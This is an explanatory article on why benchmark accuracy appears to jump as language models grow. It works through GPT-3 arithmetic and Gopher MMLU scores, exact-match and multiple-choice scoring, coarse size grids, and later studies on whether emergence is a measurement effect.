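# Why benchmark accuracy can jump as language models grow, and what a coarse grid of model sizes hides

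## What does a plot of accuracy against model size show, and what counts as an emergent jump?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually train these models in families that share a design and training text but differ in size. They then test each model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and plot accuracy (the share of right answers) against size. For many tasks, accuracy stays close to that of random guessing over a long range of sizes, rises steeply, and then levels off, forming a stretched S. The steep rise on some well-known plots surprised researchers, who began calling the abilities behind it emergent. They disagree about how much of the surprise comes from the models and how much from the way people measure them.

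### Reading the plot

Each point shows one trained model's score on one task. The horizontal axis shows model size, N, which is the number of parameters, the values that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes up as much room as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. The vertical axis shows accuracy on a linear scale.

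This choice of axes strongly affects how steep a rise looks. The GPT-3 family has eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the second largest has 13 billion. On a linear axis, the seven smaller models would fall in the left-hand 7% of the width, and any rise between 13 billion and 175 billion would be spread across the rest. On a logarithmic axis, the same rise takes up about a third of the width and looks much steeper. The slope on a logarithmic plot shows how much accuracy changes each time model size is multiplied by a given factor.

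The size grid is the set of model sizes that a team trains and tests. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepMind's Gopher family on a grid of six sizes: 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Any line that a plot shows between two of those sizes was drawn without measurements there.

Every training run also has a seed, the number that fixes its random initial weights and the order of its data. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same text with different seeds will be different networks and perhaps get different scores. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, mention reinforcement-learning systems for Atari games whose results failed to reproduce when only the seed changed. Language models are trained differently, so this is little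 more than a reason to ask how seeds affect them. The published GPT-3 and Gopher curves have only one model per size, so they can't show how much scores vary between seeds.

Training doesn't aim at accuracy directly. It lowers the per-token loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and at a probability of one quarter the loss is 1.39, so over the two tokens together its loss is 1.04. As models grow, loss falls along something close to a power law, a relation of the form

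$$L(N) = a\,N^{-\alpha}$$

in which loss is proportional to a fixed negative power of size (data or compute can take the place of size). With an exponent α of 0.1, every tenfold growth multiplies the loss by 0.79, which would take it from 3.0 to 2.4 and then to 1.9. On a plot with two logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and Ganguli and colleagues stress how well the line fits, over dozens of data points and several orders of magnitude. The smoothness of loss is the reason why a sudden change in accuracy looks odd in the first place.

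Accuracy runs between a chance floor and a ceiling. The chance floor is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. When the model must write out its answer, the floor is close to zero. For example, answering "999" to every sum of two random numbers below 1,000 would be right once in a thousand times. The ceiling is the accuracy at which the curve levels off, whatever the cause. For RACE-h, a reading test from high-school exams, Rae and colleagues quote a human ceiling of 94.2%. Ceilings can be below 100% because some questions have wrong labels, or because of Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible predictor would have when the input does not fully determine the answer.

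The S-shaped curve then has three parts: a flat start along the chance floor, a rise, and a plateau at the ceiling.

### Sharp, and unforeseen

The usual definition of emergence comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of results from several model families. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They add that accuracy stays near random up to some critical scale and is well above random after it, so nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

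Calling a jump emergent combines two claims, that accuracy rises sharply and that the rise could not have been predicted from the scores of smaller models. The two often appear together. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the survey, more or less merge them by describing tasks as either growing predictably with scale or surging unpredictably at a threshold. But either claim can be true without the other. Suppose three model families had all improved sharply on some task near 10 billion parameters. If a fourth did the same, its rise would be sharp but expected. Or suppose accuracy stayed at 25% up to 1 billion parameters, then gained five points with every tenfold increase in size. That rise would be gradual, but nobody could have predicted it from the flat scores before it.

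Neither sharpness nor unpredictability has a numerical threshold. The short definition of emergence doesn't require sharpness. If only two models are tested, and one scores at chance and the other above it, the ability counts as emergent even if accuracy would have risen gradually between those sizes. Whether a rise is unpredictable depends on what the forecaster extrapolates. Here, an emergent jump means a rise from near-chance to well-above-chance accuracy that extrapolating from smaller models' scores would not have predicted. This definition doesn't specify how narrow the range of model sizes must be, which seems right because most published grids include too few sizes to determine it.

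Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses, illustrate the unpredictability claim well. Wei and colleagues recount that GPT-3 stayed at chance even at 175 billion parameters when the prompt held a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had no such redesign, later rose above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's flat results were therefore poor evidence of whether, or at what size, scaling would help.

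The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. In the survey, accuracy on a basic arithmetic benchmark starts to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. DeepMind's Chinchilla scores well above chance on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, which was trained with similar compute. Wei and colleagues therefore don't treat any single measure of scale as the right one, and they expect better training data to change the thresholds.

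Their main plots put training compute on the horizontal axis instead of parameters. For GPT-3 and Gopher, this makes little difference. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and every model in both families was trained on 300 billion tokens, so converting parameters to compute multiplies each position on the axis by the same number. On a logarithmic axis, that shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. This would not hold for a family in which larger models were also trained on more text.

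### Addition in GPT-3, exams in Gopher

Ganguli and colleagues contrast the smooth fall in loss with abrupt changes in performance on three tasks. Their best-known example is three-digit addition. They report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters get under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model gets 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model gets 80%.

The scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its authors wrote 2,000 random problems per task, put 50 worked examples in the prompt, and scored by exact match, a metric that gives credit only when every token of the answer is right. They ran all eight sizes:

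| Model size (parameters) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The six smallest of the eight models, up to 6.7 billion parameters, all score under 1% and form the flat start of the three-digit curve. Only the 13-billion model lies inside the rise, near the bottom. The next model is 13 times larger, nearly four doublings, and scores 72 points higher, with no model trained in between. The plot also doesn't show where the curve levels off, because 80.4% is the score of the largest model.

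A simple extrapolation from the first six scores badly underestimates the jump. Those scores aren't perfectly flat. The smallest model got 3 of the 2,000 sums right and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18, a sixfold gain for a 54-fold growth in size. Extending that trend as a power law gives an accuracy of about 1.2% at 13 billion parameters and 3.9% at 175 billion, but the actual scores were 8.4% and 80.4%. This method is crude, but it is the kind of extrapolation the definition refers to.

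On two-digit addition, with the same models and scoring, accuracy starts to rise at 2.7 billion parameters and is above 50% at 13 billion. Those results would have given some warning of the jump in three-digit addition. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the largest model's high scores. When the GPT-3 team searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, they found 17, and the model's wrong answers often looked like a failure to carry a 1.

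Papers also differ in where they place the jump. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where the model still gets more than nine sums in ten wrong. Ganguli and colleagues put the transition for arithmetic between 6 billion and 175 billion, depending on the operation and the number of digits. These figures don't conflict, because the 13 billion figure marks the first clear departure from chance and the range covers the whole climb. But a reader who compares "emergence scales" across papers should check whether each paper reports the start of the climb or its full range.

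The other famous case is Gopher on MMLU. Ganguli and colleagues report scores under 30% for every model below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Rae and colleagues give the detailed results: 25.7% at 417 million parameters, 27.3% at 1.4 billion, 29.5% at 7.1 billion and 60.0% at 280 billion, so the 7.1-billion model also scored under 30%. The three smaller models gained about three points per tenfold increase in size. Extending that trend gives roughly 34% at 280 billion, 26 points too low, which makes the case decent evidence for the unpredictability claim. It is almost no evidence for the sharpness claim, because the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 39 with no tested size between them, and the scores fit a steady climb across that gap as well as a sudden step within it.

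GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU at 175 billion parameters, belongs on a separate curve because it was trained on different data. Using its score to fill the gap would make the climb look gradual.

The 60% average over 57 subjects also combines subjects that jumped with subjects that did not improve. Between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, accuracy on marketing questions rose from 27.4% to 83.3%, while accuracy on abstract algebra went from 28.0% to 25.0%, which is chance. The curve had not reached a plateau either, if the estimate of 89.8% for human experts is any guide to the ceiling.

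People who forecast from other evidence did better than the straight line. In September 2021, competitors on a forecasting platform predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, at least half a year earlier than they predicted, but its score was not a complete surprise. The comparison is loose, because the forecasters were predicting the best score of any model over time rather than how one family's score changes with size. Still, it suggests that "unpredictable" in the definition should mean only unpredictable from the accuracy of smaller models in the same family.

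The third example in Ganguli and colleagues shows a smaller jump. A family of Google models that write computer programs went from solving 6% of problems to 13% as size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the preceding two orders of magnitude. The grid of model sizes is fine enough here to show a quick change, but the gain is only seven percentage points, and whether that counts as well above chance is a matter of judgment.

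Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on a single task to daily weather, and loss to a seasonal average. Performance on one task can jump while loss falls smoothly because that task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so a sudden change there barely affects the overall loss. The analogy doesn't explain why performance on a particular task would change suddenly.

Some evidence also suggests that models can improve with size before their accuracy starts to rise. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a test in which GPT-3 models of different sizes were asked who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones gave most of the probability to George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. Accuracy on the second question would be zero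 for both the smallest and the mid-sized models, although the mid-sized ones had plainly recognized that the answer should be a president. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly with size across the whole range.

A jump in the plot may come from the metric, the choice of model sizes, the seed, the model itself, or several of these together. Any of them could have contributed to GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. The scoring gives no credit for getting two of three digits right, and there is a 13-fold gap between model sizes where accuracy changes most. Each size has only one training run, and the largest model may well have learned a procedure for carrying that the smaller ones lack.

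## Why does a smooth fall in loss produce an S-shaped accuracy curve?

Per-token loss falls smoothly as language models grow, yet GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition stays under 1% for six model sizes and then climbs to 80%. The scoring rule is one reason the two curves differ. Exact match requires every token in an answer to be right, so it in effect multiplies the tokens' probabilities. A multiple-choice test gives credit only when the right option scores higher than every wrong one. Either rule can turn a smooth trend in probabilities into an S-shaped accuracy curve. The curve is steeper when loss on the task itself falls faster, and for GPT-3's addition problems that loss must have fallen far faster than the overall loss.

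### From per-token loss to exact match

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, derive the S-shape with a short calculation. They start from a power law for the loss on each token of the answer:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here c is the size at which the loss equals 1. Since loss is a negative log probability, reversing the logarithm gives the probability of the right token:

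$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{-\alpha}}$$

This is 37% at size c and approaches 100% as N grows. An answer of K tokens earns credit only if all K are right. If the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, accuracy is p multiplied by itself K times:

$$A(N) = p(N)^K = e^{-K(N/c)^{-\alpha}}$$

The table below shows this calculation for α = 1 and c = 1 billion parameters, with each model five times larger than the one before.

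| Model size (parameters) | Loss per token | Accuracy, one-token answer | Accuracy, five-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 5 | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 36.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 billion | 0.2 | 81.9% | 36.8% |
| 25 billion | 0.04 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| 125 billion | 0.008 | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The loss falls by the same factor at every step, while accuracy stays near zero, rises and then levels off. The five-token column repeats the one-token column one row lower, so on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. In general, a model must be K^(1/α) times larger to reach the same accuracy on a K-token answer as on a one-token answer. For five tokens, that factor is 5 if α is 1, 25 if α is 0.5, and about 114 if α is 0.34.

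Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo associate sharp jumps with longer answers, which seems to contradict this. The two are consistent because a plot covers only the model sizes that somebody trained. If the smallest model in the table had 1 billion parameters, the one-token curve would begin at 37%, with no flat start. The five-token curve would begin below 1% and reach 82% by 25 billion, and it would look like a jump because the plot would include its flat start.

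### How wide the rise is

The transition width is the factor by which model size must grow for accuracy to go from 10% to 90% of its full rise. To find it, take the logarithm of the accuracy formula:

$$-\ln A(N) = K\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The left side is the loss on the whole answer. It equals 2.303 when accuracy is 10% and 0.105 when accuracy is 90%, so this loss has to fall by a factor of 21.9. Because it falls in proportion to N^(−α), the transition width is

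$$W = 21.9^{1/\alpha}$$

The width of the rise depends only on the exponent α, not on K or c. It is about 22-fold for α = 1, 478-fold for α = 0.5 and 8,700-fold for α = 0.34. A 22-fold width would fit between two or three neighbouring sizes of a typical published grid. An 8,700-fold width would exceed the size range of the GPT-3 family, whose largest model is 1,400 times the size of its smallest.

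ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides about the paper, writes accuracy as exp(−Ae^(−αx)), where x is the natural logarithm of N and A is now a constant that contains the answer length. Changing A shifts the curve sideways, and changing α stretches or squeezes it. The slides' example of a nearly discontinuous curve uses A = 10,000 and α = 10. The large α makes the curve abrupt, but an exponent of 10 is extreme because every tenfold growth in model size would cut the loss ten-billion-fold.

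The curve is also lopsided. With α = 1, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 10% as the model grows 3-fold, from 10% to 50% as it grows another 3.3-fold, and from 50% to 90% as it grows another 6.6-fold. Accuracy therefore rises from near zero more quickly than it approaches 100%, which helps explain why the start of the climb attracts most of the attention.

### What exponent would GPT-3's addition scores need?

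Two scores are enough to estimate α for a task, because the answer length and c cancel again. The estimate that follows is a rough calculation from the published scores and does not appear in any of these papers.

Ganguli and colleagues give 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Those accuracies correspond to whole-answer losses of 2.53 and 0.22. The loss fell by a factor of 11.3 while the model grew by a factor of 13.5, so

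$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 11.3}{\ln 13.5} \approx 0.93$$

Extending the same curve down to 6 billion parameters gives an accuracy of about 0.6%, consistent with the reported figure of under 1%. The transition would span about a 28-fold range of model sizes.

The calculation assumes that tokens are independent and that the loss can fall to zero, with no irreducible part. It also treats accuracy as the probability of producing the right answer when tokens are drawn at random from the model's distribution. Always choosing the most probable token usually gives higher accuracy than this once the right token is the most probable.

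*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same formula without assuming independence. The probability of a whole answer is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The demanding assumption is that the loss on every token falls with the same exponent. If that holds and no token's loss has an irreducible part, the product is exp(−CN^(−α)), where C is the sum of the tokens' separate constants.

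Accuracy is hard to predict from the number of digits in an answer, because a token can hold more than one digit. Hu and colleagues note that "123" can be written with one, two or three tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary. This doesn't affect the estimate of α, which doesn't use K, but it makes any prediction about length unreliable. Such predictions also do poorly on GPT-3. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest model scored 25.5% on four-digit addition and 9.3% on five-digit. If longer sums differed only in having more digits to get right, a score of 80.4% on three digits would imply about 75% on four. The drop to 25.5% means that each digit of a longer sum is also harder to get right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede in an appendix that a constant per-token error rate is "empirically false".

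The smaller GPT-3 models are a tougher test of the formula. At 6.7 billion parameters, it predicts an accuracy of 0.9%, exactly the published score. At 2.7 billion, it predicts 0.002%, but that model got 15 of the 2,000 sums right, or 0.75%. The power law can't be correct at that size, because it implies a loss of about 11 on the whole answer, while guessing at random among the 1,999 possible sums gives a loss of only 7.6. A model that has learned roughly how large the sum should be will have an even lower loss.

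The scores suggest that the loss on the task fell faster with model size above 6.7 billion parameters. From 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the whole-answer loss implied by accuracy falls from 6.5 to 4.7, an exponent of about 0.08. From 6.7 billion to 175 billion, the exponent is about 0.94. Lucky guesses could explain some of this difference by hiding early gains in skill. But two-digit addition shows the same pattern at accuracies where luck matters less. Its implied exponent is 0.14 from 2.7 billion to 6.7 billion parameters and 1.9 from 6.7 billion to 13 billion. Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which the performance of their own, smaller models rose faster than the formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence.

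So exact match explains the S-shape reasonably well from about 7 billion parameters upwards, but it doesn't explain why the loss on sums began to fall so quickly at that point.

The exponent of 0.93 is much larger than published exponents for the overall loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used the formula above and fitted an exponent of about 0.076 for model size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues allowed for an irreducible part of the loss and fitted about 0.34 to the part that shrinks with size. Making a model ten times larger divides the overall loss by 1.2 under the first exponent and the reducible part by 2.2 under the second, whereas it divided GPT-3's loss on three-digit sums by about 8.5.

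If the loss on sums had fallen as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues' overall loss, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% would have required a model about 4 × 10^17 times larger, so nobody would have seen a jump. The metric can produce a visible jump only if the task's own loss falls much faster than the average loss over all text. That faster fall depends on what the models learn and when, and the choice of metric doesn't explain it.

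### Multiple choice and the spread of thresholds

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't depend on a long product of token probabilities, because the model only has to rank a few options. On a single question, accuracy is a step function of model size. Up to some size the model gets the question wrong, or right by luck, and above that size it gets it right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute jumps on such tests to this discontinuity. But a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and if their steps come at different sizes, the average can be smooth.

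Suppose that each question has a threshold, which is a model size above which the family always answers it correctly. Below the threshold the model guesses. Let g be the chance floor and F(N) the share of questions whose threshold is below N, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of thresholds. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = g + (1-g)\,F(N)$$

On this view, the S-shaped curve shows how difficulty varies within the benchmark. It is flat at model sizes where few questions have their thresholds and gets steeper where there are more.

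On a four-option test, the questions' thresholds might follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, centred on 10 billion parameters. If about two-thirds of the thresholds lie within a factor of 3.2 of the centre, accuracy is 27% at 1 billion parameters, 62.5% at 10 billion and 98% at 100 billion, and the transition width is 19-fold. If two-thirds lie only within a factor of 10, accuracy is already 37% at 1 billion and the width is about 370-fold. Questions written to one template, such as sums with a fixed number of digits, probably have thresholds close together. Thresholds across MMLU's subjects should be widely spread, which fits Gopher's uneven gains across those subjects.

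The thresholds can form more than one cluster. If half the questions had thresholds near 1 billion parameters and half near 100 billion, accuracy would rise from 25% to 62.5%, stay there over a wide range of model sizes, and then rise again. A team that had trained no model larger than 30 billion parameters could easily conclude, wrongly, that larger models would do no better.

The same averaging applies to exact match. Hu and colleagues observed that a small model can have a success rate near 100% on easy questions and near zero on hard ones, so they fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the results. An average of curves is never steeper at any point than the steepest curve. Mixing questions of different difficulty therefore tends to make a jump more gradual, and if accuracy on a benchmark jumps sharply, many of its questions must improve sharply at about the same model size.

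Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, provide real curves to compare with this picture. At Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in a run of 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks, most of which showed a usable rise. On ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), accuracy curved upwards at low training compute and flattened at high compute. A plain power law in accuracy can't do that, because it only ever flattens. They got a good fit by making the negative logarithm of accuracy a power law in compute:

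$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here Q is accuracy and C is training compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. In the threshold picture, this rescaled accuracy is F(N). They estimated the chance level by training ten very small models and averaging their scores.

This is the same exact-match formula with compute in place of size, but the exponents aren't directly comparable. Each model in the main series was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and an exponent for compute must be doubled to get the exponent for size. A rise that takes a 100-fold increase in compute would take only a tenfold increase in parameters.

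The good fit does not strongly support the exact-match explanation, because several of the benchmarks do not involve exact match and a suitable spread of thresholds would give the same curve. Krajewski and colleagues call their formula empirical and leave its connection to question difficulty as an open problem. When they tested predictions for larger models, they excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. Those fits therefore provide little evidence about the flat start of the curve.

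The threshold explanation also has a weakness, because some distribution of thresholds will fit any rising accuracy curve. It can be tested only on individual questions, where it predicts that once one model in a family answers a question correctly, every larger model in that family will too.

### Why the wrong options matter

That claim often fails, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why by following the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score. The calculation starts with the log probability of the right option among everything the model could have written. Removing the logarithm gives an ordinary probability. The next step discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, the question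 counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

The score depends only on the right option until the options' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, after which it depends on the wrong options too. In their example, the right answer to a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong options, at 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one wrong option has all of it. With four options, a probability above 0.5 for the right option guarantees a right answer, and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer. Between those values, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

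This means that a model can give the right answer a higher probability and still be marked wrong. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the strongest wrong option 0.01, with most of the rest on text that isn't among the options. A larger model, which has learned what an answer to such a question looks like, gives them 0.20 and 0.30. The loss on the right option drops from 3.9 to 1.6, but the larger model gets the question wrong where the small one got it right. Cases like this could well be common. On several benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but that for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

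To measure how much information each step destroys, they calculated how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute in five model families, including checkpoints saved during training. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right option. When the score was restricted to the listed options, only about 40% did. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations again. The correlations fell in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

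The drop from 90% to 40% is the more convincing part of this evidence. Some of the later drop occurs because accuracy on a single question is only right or wrong, which limits how high a rank correlation can be. Even if a question flipped from wrong to right once and never flipped back, its rank correlation with compute would be only about 0.87 if the flip came halfway through the set of models, and about 0.52 if only the top tenth got it right. Low correlations for accuracy are therefore compatible with the threshold picture. This effect can't explain the earlier drop, at the rescaling step, because the score is still a continuous number at that point.

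Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a large benchmark, because the effect of moving probability from one wrong option to another depends on whether either was close to beating the right one. The average probability of wrong options across a benchmark is a poor guide to how many questions are close to switching between right and wrong. A smooth and predictable loss on the right answers is consistent with many accuracy curves, including one that stays flat over a wide range of model sizes.

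### When gains and losses cancel

A flat start could also result from gains and losses that cancel out. If accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on one half of a benchmark and fell from 20% to 10% on the other, the average would stay at 25%. Once both halves began to improve, the average would climb quickly.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that this happens on six multiple-choice tasks known for emergent jumps. They tested 56 publicly available models from many families and plotted performance against training compute. For MMLU, they sorted the 14,042 questions into ten difficulty groups, based on how well models below the compute level where accuracy starts to climb did on each question. Their main measure was a graded score based on the probability a model gives the right option among those listed, which can improve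 before the model's answer becomes correct.

As compute increased, the score on the easiest questions rose, fell, then rose again, while the score on the hardest questions fell and later rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until the easy questions began their second rise, and at about that point the overall benchmark score began to rise sharply. This pattern has also been used to forecast that rise.

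For the hard questions, they suggest that models first learn a simpler task that leads to the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks what heat "doesn't flow" between, according to the second law of thermodynamics. A model that overlooks the negation will prefer the opposite answer. Models below the point where accuracy starts to climb gave the right option an average probability of 0.18, less than the 0.25 of an even guess, and gave 0.29 to the option that would be right without the negation. This is suggestive but not clear evidence, because another wrong option also got 0.29, and overlooking the negation would not explain that. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

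Sorting the questions by difficulty in this way can produce misleading patterns. When the average over a benchmark is flat, a rise in one group of questions must be offset by a fall in others, so some cancellation is bound to appear. And when models near chance determine which questions count as easy, the easy group will include questions that those models got right by luck. Some of the published examples look like luck. One of the "easiest" questions asks roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. On another, which involves adding two long polynomials, a model with 160 million parameters gave the right option a probability of 0.72, while a model with 1 billion gave it 0.26. The smaller model is unlikely to have done the algebra. If a larger model loses a lucky preference like this, the curve falls in the middle just as it would if skill had declined.

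Some of their other results suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. The pattern didn't appear on ARC, HellaSwag or a third task on which accuracy improves steadily with scale, even though they sorted those questions the same way. This is only partly reassuring, because luck has less effect on the sorting when models already score well above chance. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another set would be a better check.

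The pattern is also less complete in accuracy than in the graded score. Accuracy on the easy questions still rises, falls and rises again. On the hardest questions it drops to near zero and stays there, because accuracy doesn't show a model's gradual recovery from a wrong preference. When Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with the right option's raw probability, before rescaling to the listed options, the declines disappeared on two of the three tasks they checked, arithmetic and questions in Persian. On those two tasks, the right option's share shrank because the wrong options gained probability faster, not because larger models became less likely to produce the right answer.

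## Does the jump disappear with a finer metric or a larger test set?

The jump disappears on some tasks. If researchers give partial credit, or ask enough questions to catch a small model's rare successes, the flat start of the curve can become a slow climb. On other tasks, including MMLU, scores stay flat and then rise even under a graded metric. Even when a metric improves smoothly, researchers have rarely managed to use it to predict when exact-match or multiple-choice accuracy will rise.

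### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

If exact match creates the jump, then scoring the same answers differently should remove it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt.

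Under exact match, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed low and then jumped. The second metric was token edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements that turn the model's answer into the right one. If the right answer is 5824 and the model writes 5834, exact match gives no credit, but the edit distance is 1 when each digit is a token. The average distance fell steadily as the models grew.

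The exact-match formula predicts this. If each of K tokens is right with probability p, the expected number of wrong tokens is about K(1 − p). The table adds this number to the earlier example of a five-token answer, where the per-token loss is 1 at 1 billion parameters and falls fivefold at each step.

| Model size (parameters) | Exact match | Average wrong tokens, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | about 0% | 4.97 |
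| 1 billion | 0.7% | 3.16 |
| 5 billion | 36.8% | 0.91 |
| 25 billion | 81.9% | 0.20 |
| 125 billion | 96.1% | 0.04 |

Between 200 million and 1 billion parameters, the number of wrong tokens falls by more than a third while exact match barely changes, so edit distance shows improvement at smaller sizes. But it is no more gradual, because on a logarithmic size axis its fall has the same shape as the later rise in exact match. Each metric makes 45% of its full change in one fivefold step, from 1 billion to 5 billion parameters for edit distance and from 5 billion to 25 billion for exact match. If the loss on a task fell very fast with size, edit distance would drop abruptly too. The GPT-3 plots can't rule out a steep fall between model sizes, because they include only four models and the largest two differ 26-fold in size.

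### How small an accuracy can a test detect?

The other proposed cause is a test with too few questions. On a test of n questions, the lowest score above zero is 1/n, so a model with a lower true accuracy will often score zero. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table has a true accuracy of 0.67%. On 100 questions, it has a 51% chance of getting none right, and if that happens, a reader of the plot would conclude that it can't do the task. On 2,000 questions, it would get about 13 right.

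When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more test problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

A longer test extends the visible curve less than one might hope. Setting accuracy equal to 1/n in the exact-match formula gives the size at which a model should get about one question right:

$$N = c\left(\frac{K}{\ln n}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

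As before, c is the size at which the per-token loss is 1. The model size at which one correct answer is expected depends on the number of questions only through its logarithm. With α = 1, going from 100 questions to 10,000 halves that size, from about 1.09 billion parameters to 540 million in the table's example. At 200 million parameters, the predicted accuracy is about 1 in 70 billion, which is too low for any practical test to detect.

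Non-zero scores don't make the rise predictable either. The smaller GPT-3 models all got a few three-digit sums right, but extrapolating from those scores still did not predict the jump.

Hu and colleagues get a finer resolution without writing new questions. Their method, PassUntil, draws random answers to a question until r of them pass, and counts the K answers this took. The estimated success rate is

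$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

If the first pass comes on the 4,000th answer, the estimated pass rate is 0.025%. Sampling stops after r passes, with r set to 1 or 2, or after 100,000 answers if there are too few passes. The limit is 10,000 answers on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems marked by running the code.

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, but with r = 1 it is too high on average. A model with a true success rate of 1% will occasionally pass on its first or second try, giving an estimate of 100% or 50%, and these high estimates raise the average to about 4.7%. It is unclear how much this bias affected the published numbers. The published rates for two HumanEval questions are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that the number of samples was fixed for those questions. Fixing the number of samples avoids the bias.

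They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the largest model's pass rates from those of the smaller models. For the series trained on code, they predicted a HumanEval pass rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%, the smallest of their four predictions. For the series trained on code and other text, the errors were about 3% on HumanEval, 2% on questions about dates and 19% on naming films from emoji. When they fitted one curve to the whole benchmark instead of one per question, the error on the code series' HumanEval score was 9%, so the 0.05% is probably partly luck.

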